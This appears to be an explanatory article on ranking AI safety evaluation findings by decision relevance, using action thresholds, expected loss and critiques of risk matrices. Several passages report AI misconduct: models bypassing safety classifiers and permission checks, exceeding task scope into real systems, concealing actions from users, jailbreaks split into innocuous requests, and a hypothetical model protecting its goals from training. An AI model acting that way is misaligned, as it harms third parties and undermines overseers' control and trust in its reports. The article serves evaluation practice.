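# Ranking AI safety evaluation findings by their relevance to decisions

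## Safety findings and the three questions a ranking can answer

An AI safety evaluation tests what an AI model can do, how it tends to behave, or how well its safeguards work. Developers evaluate their own models, and government institutes and independent groups also run evaluations. A finding is a test result, with its evidence, that someone may have to act on, such as a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards or a biology score close to the level at which a developer has promised stronger protections.

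Evaluating a single model can produce dozens of findings, more than the people who receive them can pursue at once. After discussions within the international network of AI security and safety institutes, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) noted that evaluators must set priorities because their money, staff and time are limited. A triage scheme is a rule for ranking findings or sorting them into classes of urgency. Some schemes rate how bad a finding looks, using a severity score or a risk matrix, a table that assigns a priority to each combination of likelihood and severity categories. Value of information, a method from decision theory, instead measures how much learning more would improve a decision. These approaches can rank the same findings very differently.

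### What evaluations produce

Developers usually publish a system card with each new model, which tends to mix findings of every kind. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two levels of safeguards, is more than 200 pages long.

Much of the safety evidence is capability results, which show what a model can do. In one test, Mythos 5.1 turned known crashes in the Firefox 147 browser into attacks that could read and copy a secret in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 221 for the earlier Mythos 5. The test environment lacked the browser's process sandbox and some other defences, so a success there falls short of an attack on a real user's browser. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, separates tests of a model's outputs from tests of what people can do with the model. An uplift study is an example of the second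 type. It compares how people perform a task with and without the model, and the difference is the model's uplift, the help it gives someone beyond the tools they already have.

Other findings concern jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get past its safeguards. Trajectory Labs, a testing firm that Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours and more than 6,500 requests on Fable 5.1 and reported 11 candidate jailbreaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and concluded that in one case the model had only found and patched a flaw, which Anthropic's policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into requests that looked defensive or educational. Four of those ten sessions ended in a working exploit, each time with the help of a second, weaker model. One could count 11 safeguard failures, four or none, depending on what one thinks the safeguards are for.

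Findings about agents, which are models that carry out long tasks with tools, often come from monitoring their work. Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. In each case the model was trying to finish the user's task and showed no sign of an independent goal. Audits test for such tendencies by putting a model through many staged situations and scoring the transcripts. Auditors now also score evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the audit transcripts for the later Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher out of 10 for evaluation awareness. A score of 6 or more means that an automated judge, using readings of the model's internal states, linked the awareness to a concrete choice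 the model made. cheema complains that it remained unclear how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, and in which direction.

Other findings are incidents, in which a model affects people or systems outside the test. UK AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, with internet access on and Anthropic's cyber safeguards off. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs, and that its actions reached real people and organisations.

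### Why findings resist comparison

The most obvious obstacle to ranking safety findings is that their units, such as exploits per trial, shares of monitored completions and a judge's marks out of ten, have no common measure, and none of them measures the amount of harm. CSET describes many evaluation metrics as proxies for the risk that evaluators care about. *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for a common testing framework, describes existing measurements of dangerous capabilities as tied to one vendor, confined to one capability, or impossible to combine into a single profile. Forcing results into a single safety score also hides why a system received that score, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns.

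Rates are especially easy to misread. Nine runs in 43 is about 21%, but that is how often a behaviour occurred under particular test conditions with the safeguards off, not the chance that an ordinary customer's session will hurt somebody. Even a rate of 0.01% would amount to ten thousand events over a hundred million completions. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) distinguishes a system's capability, what it can do, from its propensity, its tendency to do it. Judging how likely a capability is to cause harm requires evidence about both.

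The harms also differ in kind. Factual errors waste users' time and money, a stolen credential hurts the owner of a computer system, and help with a pathogen could kill strangers who have never used the model. Some results are good in one respect and bad in another. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the model helped with legitimate and dual-use security work at the highest rate of any model in the comparison, but it also refused malicious requests at the lowest rate.

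Findings also vary in certainty. Some of the uncertainty is statistical. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from the Canadian government's innovation department (ISED), gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval runs from 74% to 89%, so a rival that scores 87 may be no better. More questions would narrow that interval, but they would not fix a test that measures the wrong thing. Anthropic intends to drop a biology test in which a model designs DNA fragments that evade screening by gene synthesis companies, because it doubts that a good score means the designs would work in a living cell. It classed another result, on covert influence campaigns, as inconclusive because, although the model's score fell in the range Anthropic associates with a higher tier of risk, the test appeared saturated and used simulated targets instead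 of real people.

Evaluation awareness raises further doubt, because a model that recognises a test may behave differently in it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, saw so much evaluation awareness in Claude 4.6 that it concluded its tests could not give reliable evidence of the model's alignment.

Clear measurements can still leave the conclusion uncertain. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes results from an exercise in which teams of experts produced biological research plans with Mythos 5.2. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for an earlier model, but no report had scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed its capability threshold for novel weapons, the level of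 dangerous ability at which the company has committed to stronger safeguards. Mowshowitz agreed but wanted to know what higher number would have changed the verdict. Without an answer, nobody outside the company can tell how close the results came to changing it.

Finally, different parties are responsible for responding to findings. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examined four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. All four happened in evaluations that one outside partner built. The model's instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration connected it to the open internet. The partner could correct the configuration, Anthropic could work on the model, and the owners of the affected systems could only strengthen their own defences. Evaluators also have their own interests.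 METR (2026), an independent evaluator, judged it unlikely, though uncertain, that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development. It disclosed that it worked without payment and that Anthropic could review and edit its summary before METR approved the final text. ISED recommends such disclosures. It also suggests giving developers more detail about vulnerabilities than the public gets, so two people ranking the same finding may be working from different evidence.

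### Worst, first to act on, first to study

Someone who calls a finding the top priority may mean that it is the worst, the one to act on first, or the one to study first. These are separate rankings, and a label such as "high" does not show which ranking it refers to.

A ranking by badness compares the harm that findings represent. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (Anthropic, October 2026) describes cases in which Claude, among other things, exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Anthropic considered these cases significantly less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September. That comparison helps readers keep the findings in proportion, but it does not determine what anyone should do about them.

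What to do depends on which responses are available, how burdensome they are and how well they work. Anthropic notified each government agency whose website the October cases involved and briefed the White House, although it judged the real-world impact minimal. Notifying people takes little effort. A far more serious finding may have to wait if nobody has a remedy for it. The action threshold relates harm to the burden of responding. It is the probability of harm above which acting is better than not acting.

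Whether to study a finding further is a separate question, because more knowledge has practical value only if it could lead someone to choose differently. Anthropic may skip uplift trials, which take a great deal of expert time, for models that do not push the frontier, because it considers the results unlikely to change its risk assessment. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports a recommendation from the French evaluation institute INESIA that evaluators with scarce resources first establish which decision the work will inform, for whom, and what results would change the next step. Decision relevance is the degree to which a finding, or more study of it, could change what a named decision maker does, and how much that change is worth.

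Anthropic's handling of weapons that already exist shows how far the rankings can diverge. Mythos 5.1 may be able to help a person with basic training make such a weapon, and this finding belongs near the top of any ranking by badness because the potential harm is catastrophic. But Anthropic had already treated earlier models as having that ability and applied the matching protections to this one, so it had little reason to investigate further whether the model actually has it. Its policy allows for shorter discussion in such cases. The UK AISI incident separates action from study in another way. The institute no longer enables internet access by default in its cyber tests, a change it could make without knowing why Mythos 5 had acted as it did. Anthropic examined that question in its later assessment, which it published alongside an independent report.

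### Likelihood, severity and expected loss

Likelihood here means the probability that a harm occurs if nobody intervenes. Severity means the size of the harm if it occurs. Practitioners often use "severity" more broadly. Anthropic's severity framework for jailbreaks, for example, also includes how easily an attacker could obtain the technique, which affects likelihood.

Expected loss combines the two by multiplication:

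expected loss = likelihood × size of the harm

A 10% chance of losing $50 million has an expected loss of $5 million, the average loss over many such cases. By this measure, it is equivalent to losing $5 million for certain, but a decision maker who fears large losses more than in proportion to their size would want to give them extra weight. Safety documents already express the idea of expected loss in words. For example, two of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) are that the "expected harm" from particular kinds of misalignment is low.

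The multiplication only works with real quantities, but many evaluation scores are ordinal, meaning that their numbers give an order but no distances or ratios. A 4 need not be twice a 2. Anthropic's experts rated uplift on such a scale, from 0 (nothing beyond a textbook or a simple web search) to 4 (rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert). Two chemistry experts gave Mythos 5.1 ratings that correspond to 3, comparable to consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and a third gave it 0. The mean is 2, which on the rubric stands for specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, although none of the three described the model that way. For the biology experts, Anthropic reported a median, which avoids the problem because it uses only the order of the ratings.

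A scale can be ordinal even when its scores are decimals. One of the cyber tests gives 0.2 for crashing a program through a memory error and 1.0 for taking control of what the program does next. These scores don't imply that the second outcome is five times as harmful as the first.

### Five invented findings

An invented case with known quantities makes it possible to compare triage schemes exactly. Suppose that a developer has five findings about one model:

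- **A.** A jailbreak lets users obtain help with cyberattacks.
- **B.** A biology study gives ambiguous evidence of uplift.
- **C.** The model makes frequent small factual errors.
- **D.** Working as an agent, the model leaves failed steps out of its reports.
- **E.** There is a sign that the model protects its goals during training, behaving so that training will not change them.

For each finding, the developer knows how likely the harm is, how large it would be, and how much it would cost to add a safeguard that removes it completely. The findings are independent, so learning about one or fixing it changes nothing about the others. The figures illustrate the methods and are not estimates for any real model.

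| Finding | Likelihood | Harm if it occurs ($ million) | Safeguard cost ($ million) | Expected loss ($ million) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A. Cyber jailbreak | 50% | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| B. Ambiguous biological uplift | 2% | 800 | 25 | 16 |
| C. Small factual errors | 95% | 2 | 0.5 | 1.9 |
| D. Omitted failed steps | 30% | 30 | 8 | 9 |
| E. Sign of goal protection | 0.1% | 2,000 | 40 | 2 |

Each likelihood is the chance that the harm occurs, not how often the model shows the behaviour. The 95% for C is the probability that the errors together cause $2 million of damage, and the model might still answer most questions correctly. The expected loss is 0.02 × 800 = 16 for B and 0.001 × 2,000 = 2 for E.

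Ordered by likelihood, the findings run C, A, D, B, E. Ordered by size of harm, they run E, B, D, A, C, the exact reverse. Ordered by expected loss, they run B, A, D, E, C. The last two differ by only $100,000 in expected loss, although E is a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing $2 billion and C is a near-certain loss of $2 million.

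## Deciding what a finding could change

Finding B, the ambiguous biology result, has the largest expected loss of the five, at $16 million, but its safeguard costs $25 million. A developer that added the safeguard would spend $9 million more than it could expect to save, so on these figures the finding is not worth fixing.

### Naming the decision

To rank findings by decision relevance, an evaluator first has to establish who will decide, what their options are, when they must choose, and what result would change their choice. Evaluators can easily forget the deadline, but a six-week study cannot inform a release that is a month away unless the developer is willing to wait. Waiting is then one of the options, with its own drawbacks. The study may still help someone decide later whether to restrict or withdraw the model.

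INESIA, the French institute, recommends first settling which decision an evaluation should inform. NAAIMES (2026), the international network of government institutes' guidance for outside evaluators, also begins with the evaluation's objectives. An evaluator who begins with a convenient benchmark may end up with a precise score that nobody needs. Once the decision is settled, INESIA advises starting with lightweight tests, which, in UK AISI's summary of the advice, quickly show whether there is any signal worth pursuing in depth. Evaluators should also make the limits of the work clear when they report it.

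Decision makers have very different options. A laboratory with a new model can release it on schedule, delay it or add safeguards, and its deadline is usually the launch date. An outside evaluator chooses what to test next and what to report, often before its access to the model runs out, but does not control the model's release or safeguards. A regulator may be able to inspect a developer, require tests or safeguards, or suspend a model, depending on its legal powers.

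Finding D, that an agent leaves failed steps out of its reports, could lead a laboratory to postpone a release and retrain the model. An outside evaluator might respond by comparing agents' reports with their activity logs in its next tests. A regulator whose powers cover only catastrophic risks might be unable to act on it. If, on the other hand, an evaluator discovers that its biology test has become so easy that it no longer distinguishes between new models, the evaluator needs a harder test, but a laboratory that already applies its strongest biological safeguards would not change what it does.

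Readers of a published result also make decisions, which the evaluator may know nothing about. ISED therefore asks evaluators to explain why they ran a test and which users and conditions it represents. A test in which attackers rephrase one question hundreds of times gives little indication of how often hospital staff will get a bad answer.

### The action threshold

Once the options are clear, the developer can work out how likely a harm must be to justify a response. Write *p* for the likelihood of the harm, *H* for its size and *S* for the cost of a safeguard that removes it completely. Without the safeguard, the developer faces an expected loss of *p* × *H*. With it, the developer pays *S* whether or not the harm would have happened. Acting is cheaper when

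*p* × *H* > *S*, or equivalently *p* > *S* / *H*

The action threshold is the cost of the safeguard divided by the harm, *S* / *H*. For finding A, the cyber jailbreak, the threshold is 2 / 20, or 10%, and the likelihood of 50% is far above it. For finding B, the threshold is 25 / 800, or about 3.1%, and the likelihood of 2% is below it.

| Finding | Action threshold | Likelihood | Expected gain from the safeguard ($ million) |
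|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A. Cyber jailbreak | 10% | 50% | 8 |
| B. Ambiguous biological uplift | 3.1% | 2% | −9 |
| C. Small factual errors | 25% | 95% | 1.4 |
| D. Omitted failed steps | 26.7% | 30% | 1 |
| E. Sign of goal protection | 2% | 0.1% | −38 |

The developer should fix A, C and D. C has the smallest expected loss of the five, but it is still worth fixing because its safeguard is so cheap. The probability at which a risk becomes unacceptable varies from one risk to another. A likelihood of 5% would justify the safeguards against B and E, but not those against A, C or D.

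The distance from the threshold also gives a first idea of where more evidence could matter. The likelihood of A would have to fall from 50% to below 10% before the developer should leave the jailbreak alone, so there is little reason to delay a $2 million safeguard for more research. The likelihood of B has to rise only from 2% to just above 3.1% to cross its threshold, and one good uplift study might raise the estimate that far. The value of a study also depends on the money at stake, so decision analysts compute the expected value of perfect information (EVPI), which is the most any study could be worth, and the expected value of sample information (EVSI), which is the worth of a particular imperfect study.

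The answer for B could change without new evidence about likelihood. At a likelihood of 2%, the safeguard would pay for itself if the harm were above $1.25 billion, or if an engineer got its cost below $16 million. A narrower filter that cost $10 million and prevented 70% of the harm would have a threshold of 10 / (0.7 × 800), or about 1.8%. Since 2% is above that threshold, the developer should act on B without learning more about biology. Looking for a cheaper remedy can be a better use of a month than running another test.

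The threshold also depends on whose losses count. Suppose the developer would bear only a tenth of the $20 million harm from the jailbreak, and the victims of cyberattacks would bear the rest. If the developer considered only its own losses, its threshold would be 2 / 2, or 100%, and it would gain nothing from the safeguard even if the harm were certain. A regulator that counted everyone's losses would want the safeguard at any likelihood above 10%. The two could therefore disagree about what to do even if they agreed on every fact about the jailbreak. Aversion to catastrophe lowers the threshold too. Someone who considers an $800 million disaster as bad as $1.6 billion in ordinary losses has a threshold of about 1.6% for B, and should act.

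Medicine has used this reasoning for decades. The American physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer set it out in "The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making", which appeared in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1980. Their doctor is unsure whether a patient has a disease and can withhold treatment, treat at once, or test first. If no test is available, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease exceeds

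*C* / (*C* + *B*)

where *C* is the net harm of treating a healthy patient and *B* is the net benefit of treating a sick one. The rule for safeguards is a special case. An unneeded safeguard wastes *S* and a needed one saves *H* − *S*, so the formula reduces to *S* / *H*.

Adding a test creates two thresholds in place of one. Suppose treatment helps a sick patient nine times as much as it harms a healthy one, so without a test, the doctor should treat when the probability of disease is above 10%. A free and harmless test detects 90% of sick patients and wrongly flags 10% of healthy ones. The doctor should use it when the probability of disease is between about 1.2% and 50%. Below 1.2%, so many positive results would be false alarms that the doctor should withhold treatment even after one. Above 50%, the doctor should treat even after a negative result. Outside this range, the test cannot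 change the treatment. The range shrinks if the test is expensive or dangerous.

A doctor can often take the starting probability from records of thousands of earlier patients. Nobody has such records for biological misuse of a new AI model, so a real developer would have to replace the 2% and the $800 million with rough judgements. The developer could still use the threshold to see how wrong those judgements would have to be before the choice changed.

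### From the decision to a test

Since test scores are not probabilities of harm, someone has to translate the decision into a result a test can produce. In *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?*, Gekker, Segal and colleagues (2025) describe how to do this, based on their experience of cybersecurity evaluation. They start with the decision, identify the threats that bear on it and the abilities each threat requires, then set the level at which an ability becomes dangerous.

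Their running example is an official who must decide whether to allow deployment of an AI system that might help software developers attack critical infrastructure. They first ask whether the test results will settle the matter automatically or go to experts for analysis. They assume that experts will analyse them, and that the official cares only about the coming year and one jurisdiction. These assumptions reduce the work. For example, if the jurisdiction has no nuclear plants, the analysis can leave out attacks on them.

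The official in the example worries only about insiders, meaning developers who work at the facilities. Insiders can already program and know something about the network, so tests of general coding skill or of gathering information from outside would reveal little about the added danger. They may lack the skill to move from one computer on the network to the next while keeping the ability to run malicious code. One possible threshold is a model doing this in a way that standard security software would probably miss.

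Gekker and colleagues want experts to agree on the threshold during test design, because a dispute after the results arrive does much more damage. Mowshowitz asked what higher number would have changed the verdict on Mythos 5.2. Agreeing on the threshold early would answer that question before anyone had a number to defend. Gekker and colleagues also prefer capability thresholds to risk thresholds, because experts can more easily agree on whether a model moved through a network undetected than on whether it raised the chance of a disaster by one percentage point.

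A capability threshold still requires someone to judge that a model above it makes harm likely enough to justify restricting the model. That judgement depends on how burdensome the restriction is. If a less burdensome safeguard became available, the official should be willing to use it at a lower level of capability. The procedure comes from practitioners' experience, and Gekker and colleagues leave experimental tests of it to future work.

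A regulator must also consider the burden that its required tests place on others. Since August 2025 the European Union's AI Act has required providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, and EU law requires the regulator's measures to be proportionate. *The science and practice of proportionality in AI risk evaluations* (Mougan, Morlock and colleagues, 2026) explains what this could mean for testing. An evaluation must first be suitable, meaning that it provides a minimum of information about the risk. It must also be necessary, meaning that no other evaluation is at least as informative and less burdensome. Finally, its burden must not clearly outweigh its benefit.

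The burden of a test includes the staff time and computing power needed to build and run it, as well as intrusions such as access to sensitive parts of a model or an interruption of the service. Mougan and colleagues would weigh this burden against the provider's size and the latest estimate of the model's risk, so a test that is reasonable for a large company could be excessive for a small one.

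They illustrate necessity with three evaluations of a model's ability to find and exploit flaws in open-source software. HonestCyberEval gives the model the code segments that contain planted flaws. It is cheap, and a model that fails even with this help is unlikely to succeed without it, but success is only weak evidence of danger. BountyBench is closer to the conditions in which security experts work and requires running several systems together. CyberGym covers the largest and most varied set of flaws and appears to cost the most. All three can count as necessary in the legal sense, because each provides a level of information that the other two cannot provide for the same burden. The necessity test rules out wasteful evaluations, but the regulator must still decide how much information to ask for.

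Mougan and colleagues suggest an approach to that choice much like INESIA's. The regulator could require a version of HonestCyberEval first and move to the heavier tests only if there were signs of higher risk. Skipping the heavier tests is justified only if the model's failure on the easy one can be trusted. A model may fail an easy test because the evaluator prompted it badly, or because it recognised the test and held back, and stopping there would leave a real danger unexamined. Mougan and colleagues therefore rely only on convincing, unambiguous failures.

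Mougan and colleagues judge a test by how much it reveals about a risk, not by whether its result could change a decision. They follow the precautionary principle, which also binds EU regulators, and so favour testing until evaluators are confident in their estimate of the risk. But a regulator who would demand the same safeguards after every plausible result does not need the extra confidence for that decision, even if the test is easy to run. A regulator close to an action threshold, however, may need a burdensome test to settle a small difference. Mougan and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet has a good method for weighing information against burden. They could start by asking which results would change the regulator's demands.

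### The cancelled release of GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, a model designed to do complex tasks without human help. According to the Milwaukee Sun's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in staying within its scope and authorization and in telling users what work it had done. *The Wall Street Journal* had reported that internal tests found more deception than in the previous model, including cases where GPT-6.1 Astra did not accurately disclose its actions. Ray (2026) adds in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that the model was willing to go beyond its original instructions without checking back.

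These findings resemble D in the invented case, and here they had an obvious decision maker, a date and an alternative to release. Jain said that the model had improved in other respects, such as being less lazy, but the launch still did not go ahead. OpenAI evidently required honest reporting and respect for limits, and did not let better scores elsewhere make up for failures in these areas.

Jain also said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company but has "an extremely high bar" for those it ships to users. Release exposes many more people to the model's behaviour, so the possible harm is larger and the action threshold, the probability needed to justify holding the model back, is lower. The same findings might therefore block a release without ending internal work on the model. Jain gave no figure for the bar, so outsiders cannot tell how much better GPT-6.1 Astra would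 have had to be to meet it.

The findings mattered less to a regulator, which had no release left to suspend but might still have wanted to inspect how OpenAI used the model internally. They also gave outside evaluators a reason to look for the same behaviour in OpenAI's next model.

An uncertain finding can also change what a developer does. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an earlier Astra model, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. The company could take precautions while it investigated, and loosen or tighten them when the results came in.

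### Accountability and findings without a decision

Judging findings by the decisions they could change may seem too narrow, since people also run evaluations to hold developers to account, inform the public and advance research. Professional evaluators in other fields disagree about this. IDRC (2022), a Canadian funder of development research, takes the strict view that nobody should conduct an evaluation without identifying its main intended users and uses, because "unused evaluation is a waste of limited human and financial resources." In *Priority setting for evaluation*, Spilsbury, Norgbey and Battaglino (2014) also want scarce resources to go where they do the most good, but they list accountability among the usual purposes of evaluation, with learning and better operations.

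Much of the disagreement disappears once the list of decision makers is long enough. A finding that changes nothing at the laboratory may help a hospital choose between two AI systems, a legislator decide whether to make incident reports compulsory, or a researcher choose a project. A company's board may need it to judge whether managers kept a promise. ISED similarly argues for transparency on the grounds that clear reports help regulators, companies and individual consumers assess risks and compare systems. An evaluator can ask what result would change each of these people's choices.

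A finding can be valuable before anyone knows which decision it will inform. A score recorded today may become the baseline for a model that does not exist yet. An unexplained failure at one laboratory may become important when a second laboratory sees the same thing. An analyst could in principle list every future use of a finding, but for most findings could only guess how likely each use is.

Knowing that outsiders will publish their test results can also hold a developer accountable, because it gives the developer a reason to fix problems before the tests begin, even if no reader ever acts on the report. That incentive would weaken if evaluators published only the results that had changed a decision, because the developer could hope that an embarrassing result would stay private. A laboratory that has already decided to release a model could also abuse the relevance test by calling every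 unwelcome finding irrelevant, on the grounds that it can no longer change the decision.

Decision relevance is a better test for steps that take a lot of money or time, such as further studies, safeguards and delays, than for keeping records and publishing results. Recording and publishing the result of a completed test takes little effort and does little harm, provided that details that would help attackers are left out. An expensive audit whose only purpose is accountability is harder to rank, because comparing it with a study that might change a release would require putting a number on public trust. Reserving a fixed share of the testing budget for such audits may be more honest than inventing that number.

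## Ranking with a risk matrix and where it goes wrong

To calculate an action threshold, a developer needs figures for the harm and the cost of the safeguard. A risk matrix requires only rough judgements of each finding's likelihood and severity. That is one reason armed forces, hospitals, road builders and oil companies use matrices to sort their risks. The method is quick, but it can rank a small risk above one many times larger.

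### Building a matrix and rating the five findings

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices*, a page of guidance on equipment safety, describes the usual procedure. The designer divides a likelihood axis and a severity axis into bands, typically between three and eight on each, and gives each cell a priority. The bands may be verbal, such as "remote" or "catastrophic", or have numerical limits. Users then estimate the likelihood and severity of each risk from expert judgement, past records or a detailed model, find its cell and read off the priority. Colours often mark the priorities. In the oil industry, red usually means that the company must reduce the risk, yellow that it should monitor the risk and reduce it if possible, and green that the risk is acceptable.

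The developer with the five invented findings could number the bands on each axis from 1 to 5 and multiply the two numbers to get a score for each cell. This imitates the formula for expected loss, but the band numbers are only ordinal.

| Likelihood | Harm 1: below $1 million | Harm 2: $1–10 million | Harm 3: $10–100 million | Harm 4: $100–1,000 million | Harm 5: above $1,000 million |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
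| 5: above 70% | 5 | 10 (C) | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 4: 40–70% | 4 | 8 | 12 (A) | 16 | 20 |
| 3: 10–40% | 3 | 6 | 9 (D) | 12 | 15 |
| 2: 1–10% | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 (B) | 10 |
| 1: below 1% | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 (E) |

The cyber jailbreak, A, has a 50% chance of causing $20 million of harm, so it falls into likelihood band 4 and harm band 3 and scores 12. The matrix ranks the five findings A, C, D, B, E, whereas ranking them by expected loss gives B, A, D, E, C. The matrix puts five of the ten pairs in the wrong order, as many as tossing a coin for each pair would on average. It wrongly places A, C and D above B, and C above D and E.

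The small factual errors (C) score 10 and the biology result (B) scores 8, although the expected loss from B is about eight times as large ($16 million against $1.9 million). C is about 48 times as likely as B, but the likelihood scores of 5 and 2 reduce this to a factor of 2.5. B is 400 times as harmful as C, but the harm scores of 4 and 2 reduce this to a factor of only 2.

The matrix order does match one useful ranking, by expected gain from the safeguards. This is luck, because the scores don't include the cost of a safeguard. If the safeguard against B cost $5 million instead of $25 million, its expected gain would be $11 million, the largest of the five, but B would still score 8.

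### What a consistent matrix must look like

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) worked out how far colouring the cells more carefully can remove such errors. Cox measured risk as likelihood multiplied by severity, each on a scale from 0 to 1, and put green, the lowest priority, in the bottom left corner of the matrix and red, the highest, in the top right. The colouring rules apply to every point that could fall within a cell, so they require no assumption about how common different risks are. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post for project managers, goes through the main arguments.

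Cox's weakest condition, weak consistency, requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green cell. It doesn't cover yellow cells, but it does mean that a red cell cannot share an edge with a green one. In a matrix with three equal bands on each axis, a risk with a likelihood of 0.66 and a severity of 0.66 falls in the central cell, and its value (likelihood times severity) is about 0.44. A risk with a likelihood of 0.34 and a severity of 0.68 falls in the neighbouring cell with higher severity, and its value is about 0.23. If the central cell were green and that neighbour red, the green risk would be almost twice as large as the red one.

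A red cell also cannot lie in the bottom row or the left-hand column. Every cell there includes risks with a likelihood or severity close to zero, and these risks are smaller than some in the green corner. A weakly consistent matrix therefore needs at least three colours.

Betweenness requires a risk to pass through an intermediate colour on its way from green to red when its likelihood and severity both rise gradually. No two-by-two matrix can satisfy this, because a diagonal line runs directly from the bottom left cell into the top right one.

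Consistent colouring is based on the idea that equal risks should have the same colour. A matrix cannot do this everywhere, because lines of equal risk are curved and the edges of the cells are straight. Cox therefore applies the condition only to the extreme colours, red and green. A cell must be red if it contains risks as large as those in other red cells and none as small as those in any green cell, and the reverse holds for green.

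Together, these conditions force the whole left-hand column and bottom row to be green and bar red from the second column and the second row from the bottom. With three colours and equal bands, the designer has very little choice. A three-by-three matrix must have five green cells, three yellow cells and one red cell in the top right corner. A four-by-four matrix must have seven green cells, five yellow cells and a block of four red cells. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) gives two possible colourings for a five-by-five matrix.

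Even a matrix that satisfies every rule can misrank risks when one of them is yellow. In the three-by-three version, a risk with a likelihood of 0.32 and a severity of 0.99 is green and has a value of 0.32, while a risk with a likelihood and severity of 0.35 is yellow and has a value of only 0.12. Yellow cells serve to separate red from green, so yellow does not reliably mean a medium risk. The rules also prevent any risk in the two lowest likelihood bands from being red, however severe, which is a serious drawback when ranking improbable catastrophes such as B and E.

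A matrix coloured by product scores can break even the weakest rule. Suppose the developer colours scores of 10 or more red and scores below 5 green. A finding with a likelihood of 0.9% and a harm of $900 million scores 4 and is green, although its expected loss is $8.1 million. A finding with a likelihood of 75% and a harm of $1.2 million scores 10 and is red, although its expected loss is only $0.9 million.

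### Range compression and uncertain ratings

Range compression means giving one rating to risks of very different size, as happens in the bottom right cell of the invented matrix. E shares that cell with every other finding that has a likelihood below 1% and a harm above $1 billion. A finding with a likelihood of 0.9% and a harm of $100 billion would also score 5, though its expected loss would be $900 million, 450 times that of E. Cox's theorem doesn't cover the harm band above $1 billion, because the theorem assumes that both scales have upper limits and this band has none.

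Krisper repeats an example from Cox that applies an American military standard to two fuel leaks. One spills an ounce five times an hour and the other spills ten pounds once a week. Both arguably belong in the top frequency category, so the weekly spill gets higher priority because it has higher severity. But the small spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much.

Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. The share depends on the matrix and on the mix of hazards. If likelihood and severity are independent and all values are equally common, a user can be certain of the order of about 12% of pairs from the colours of a three-by-three matrix that follows Cox's rules, and about 22% from those of a four-by-four matrix, because only a comparison of red with green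 is reliable. Many of the other pairs would also be ranked correctly, but the user could not tell which. The matrix gives no order for two risks with the same rating, so the user has to guess.

People can also disagree about which cell a risk belongs in. Cox points out that nobody can categorise severity objectively when the consequences are uncertain. Suppose a finding has a 20% chance of causing $5 million of harm and a separate 1% chance of causing $900 million. Three assessors could all follow the instructions for the invented matrix and reach different scores. One who rates the likelier outcome gets 3 × 2 = 6, one who rates the worse outcome gets 2 × 4 = 8, and one who combines them into a 21% chance of an average harm of $48 million gets 3 × 3 = 9.

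### When the worst harms are the least likely

The five invented findings follow an extreme pattern, in which each more harmful finding is also less likely. Cox showed that a negative correlation of this sort can make a matrix worse than guessing. Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, describe the example behind this result. It is a matrix with two bands on each axis, where a risk is high if both its ratings are high, low if both are low, and medium otherwise. The risks all lie on a straight line:

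likelihood = *z* − severity

where *z* is a constant. Let both scales run from 0 to 1 with the boundary at 0.5, and let *z* be 0.75. A risk with a likelihood and severity of 0.375 has a value of about 0.14 and a low rating. A risk with a likelihood of 0.65 and a severity of 0.1 has a value of 0.065 and a medium rating. The same happens all along the line, so every medium risk is smaller than every low one. Someone who relied on the matrix would get all of these comparisons wrong, and someone who tossed a coin would get about half of them right.

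The position of the line matters as much as the correlation. If *z* were 1.2 and the correlation were unchanged, the risks in the middle of the line would be the largest and would be rated high, so every high risk would correctly rank above every medium one. A negative correlation is therefore a reason to check a matrix against rough calculations, but it does not prove that the matrix is useless.

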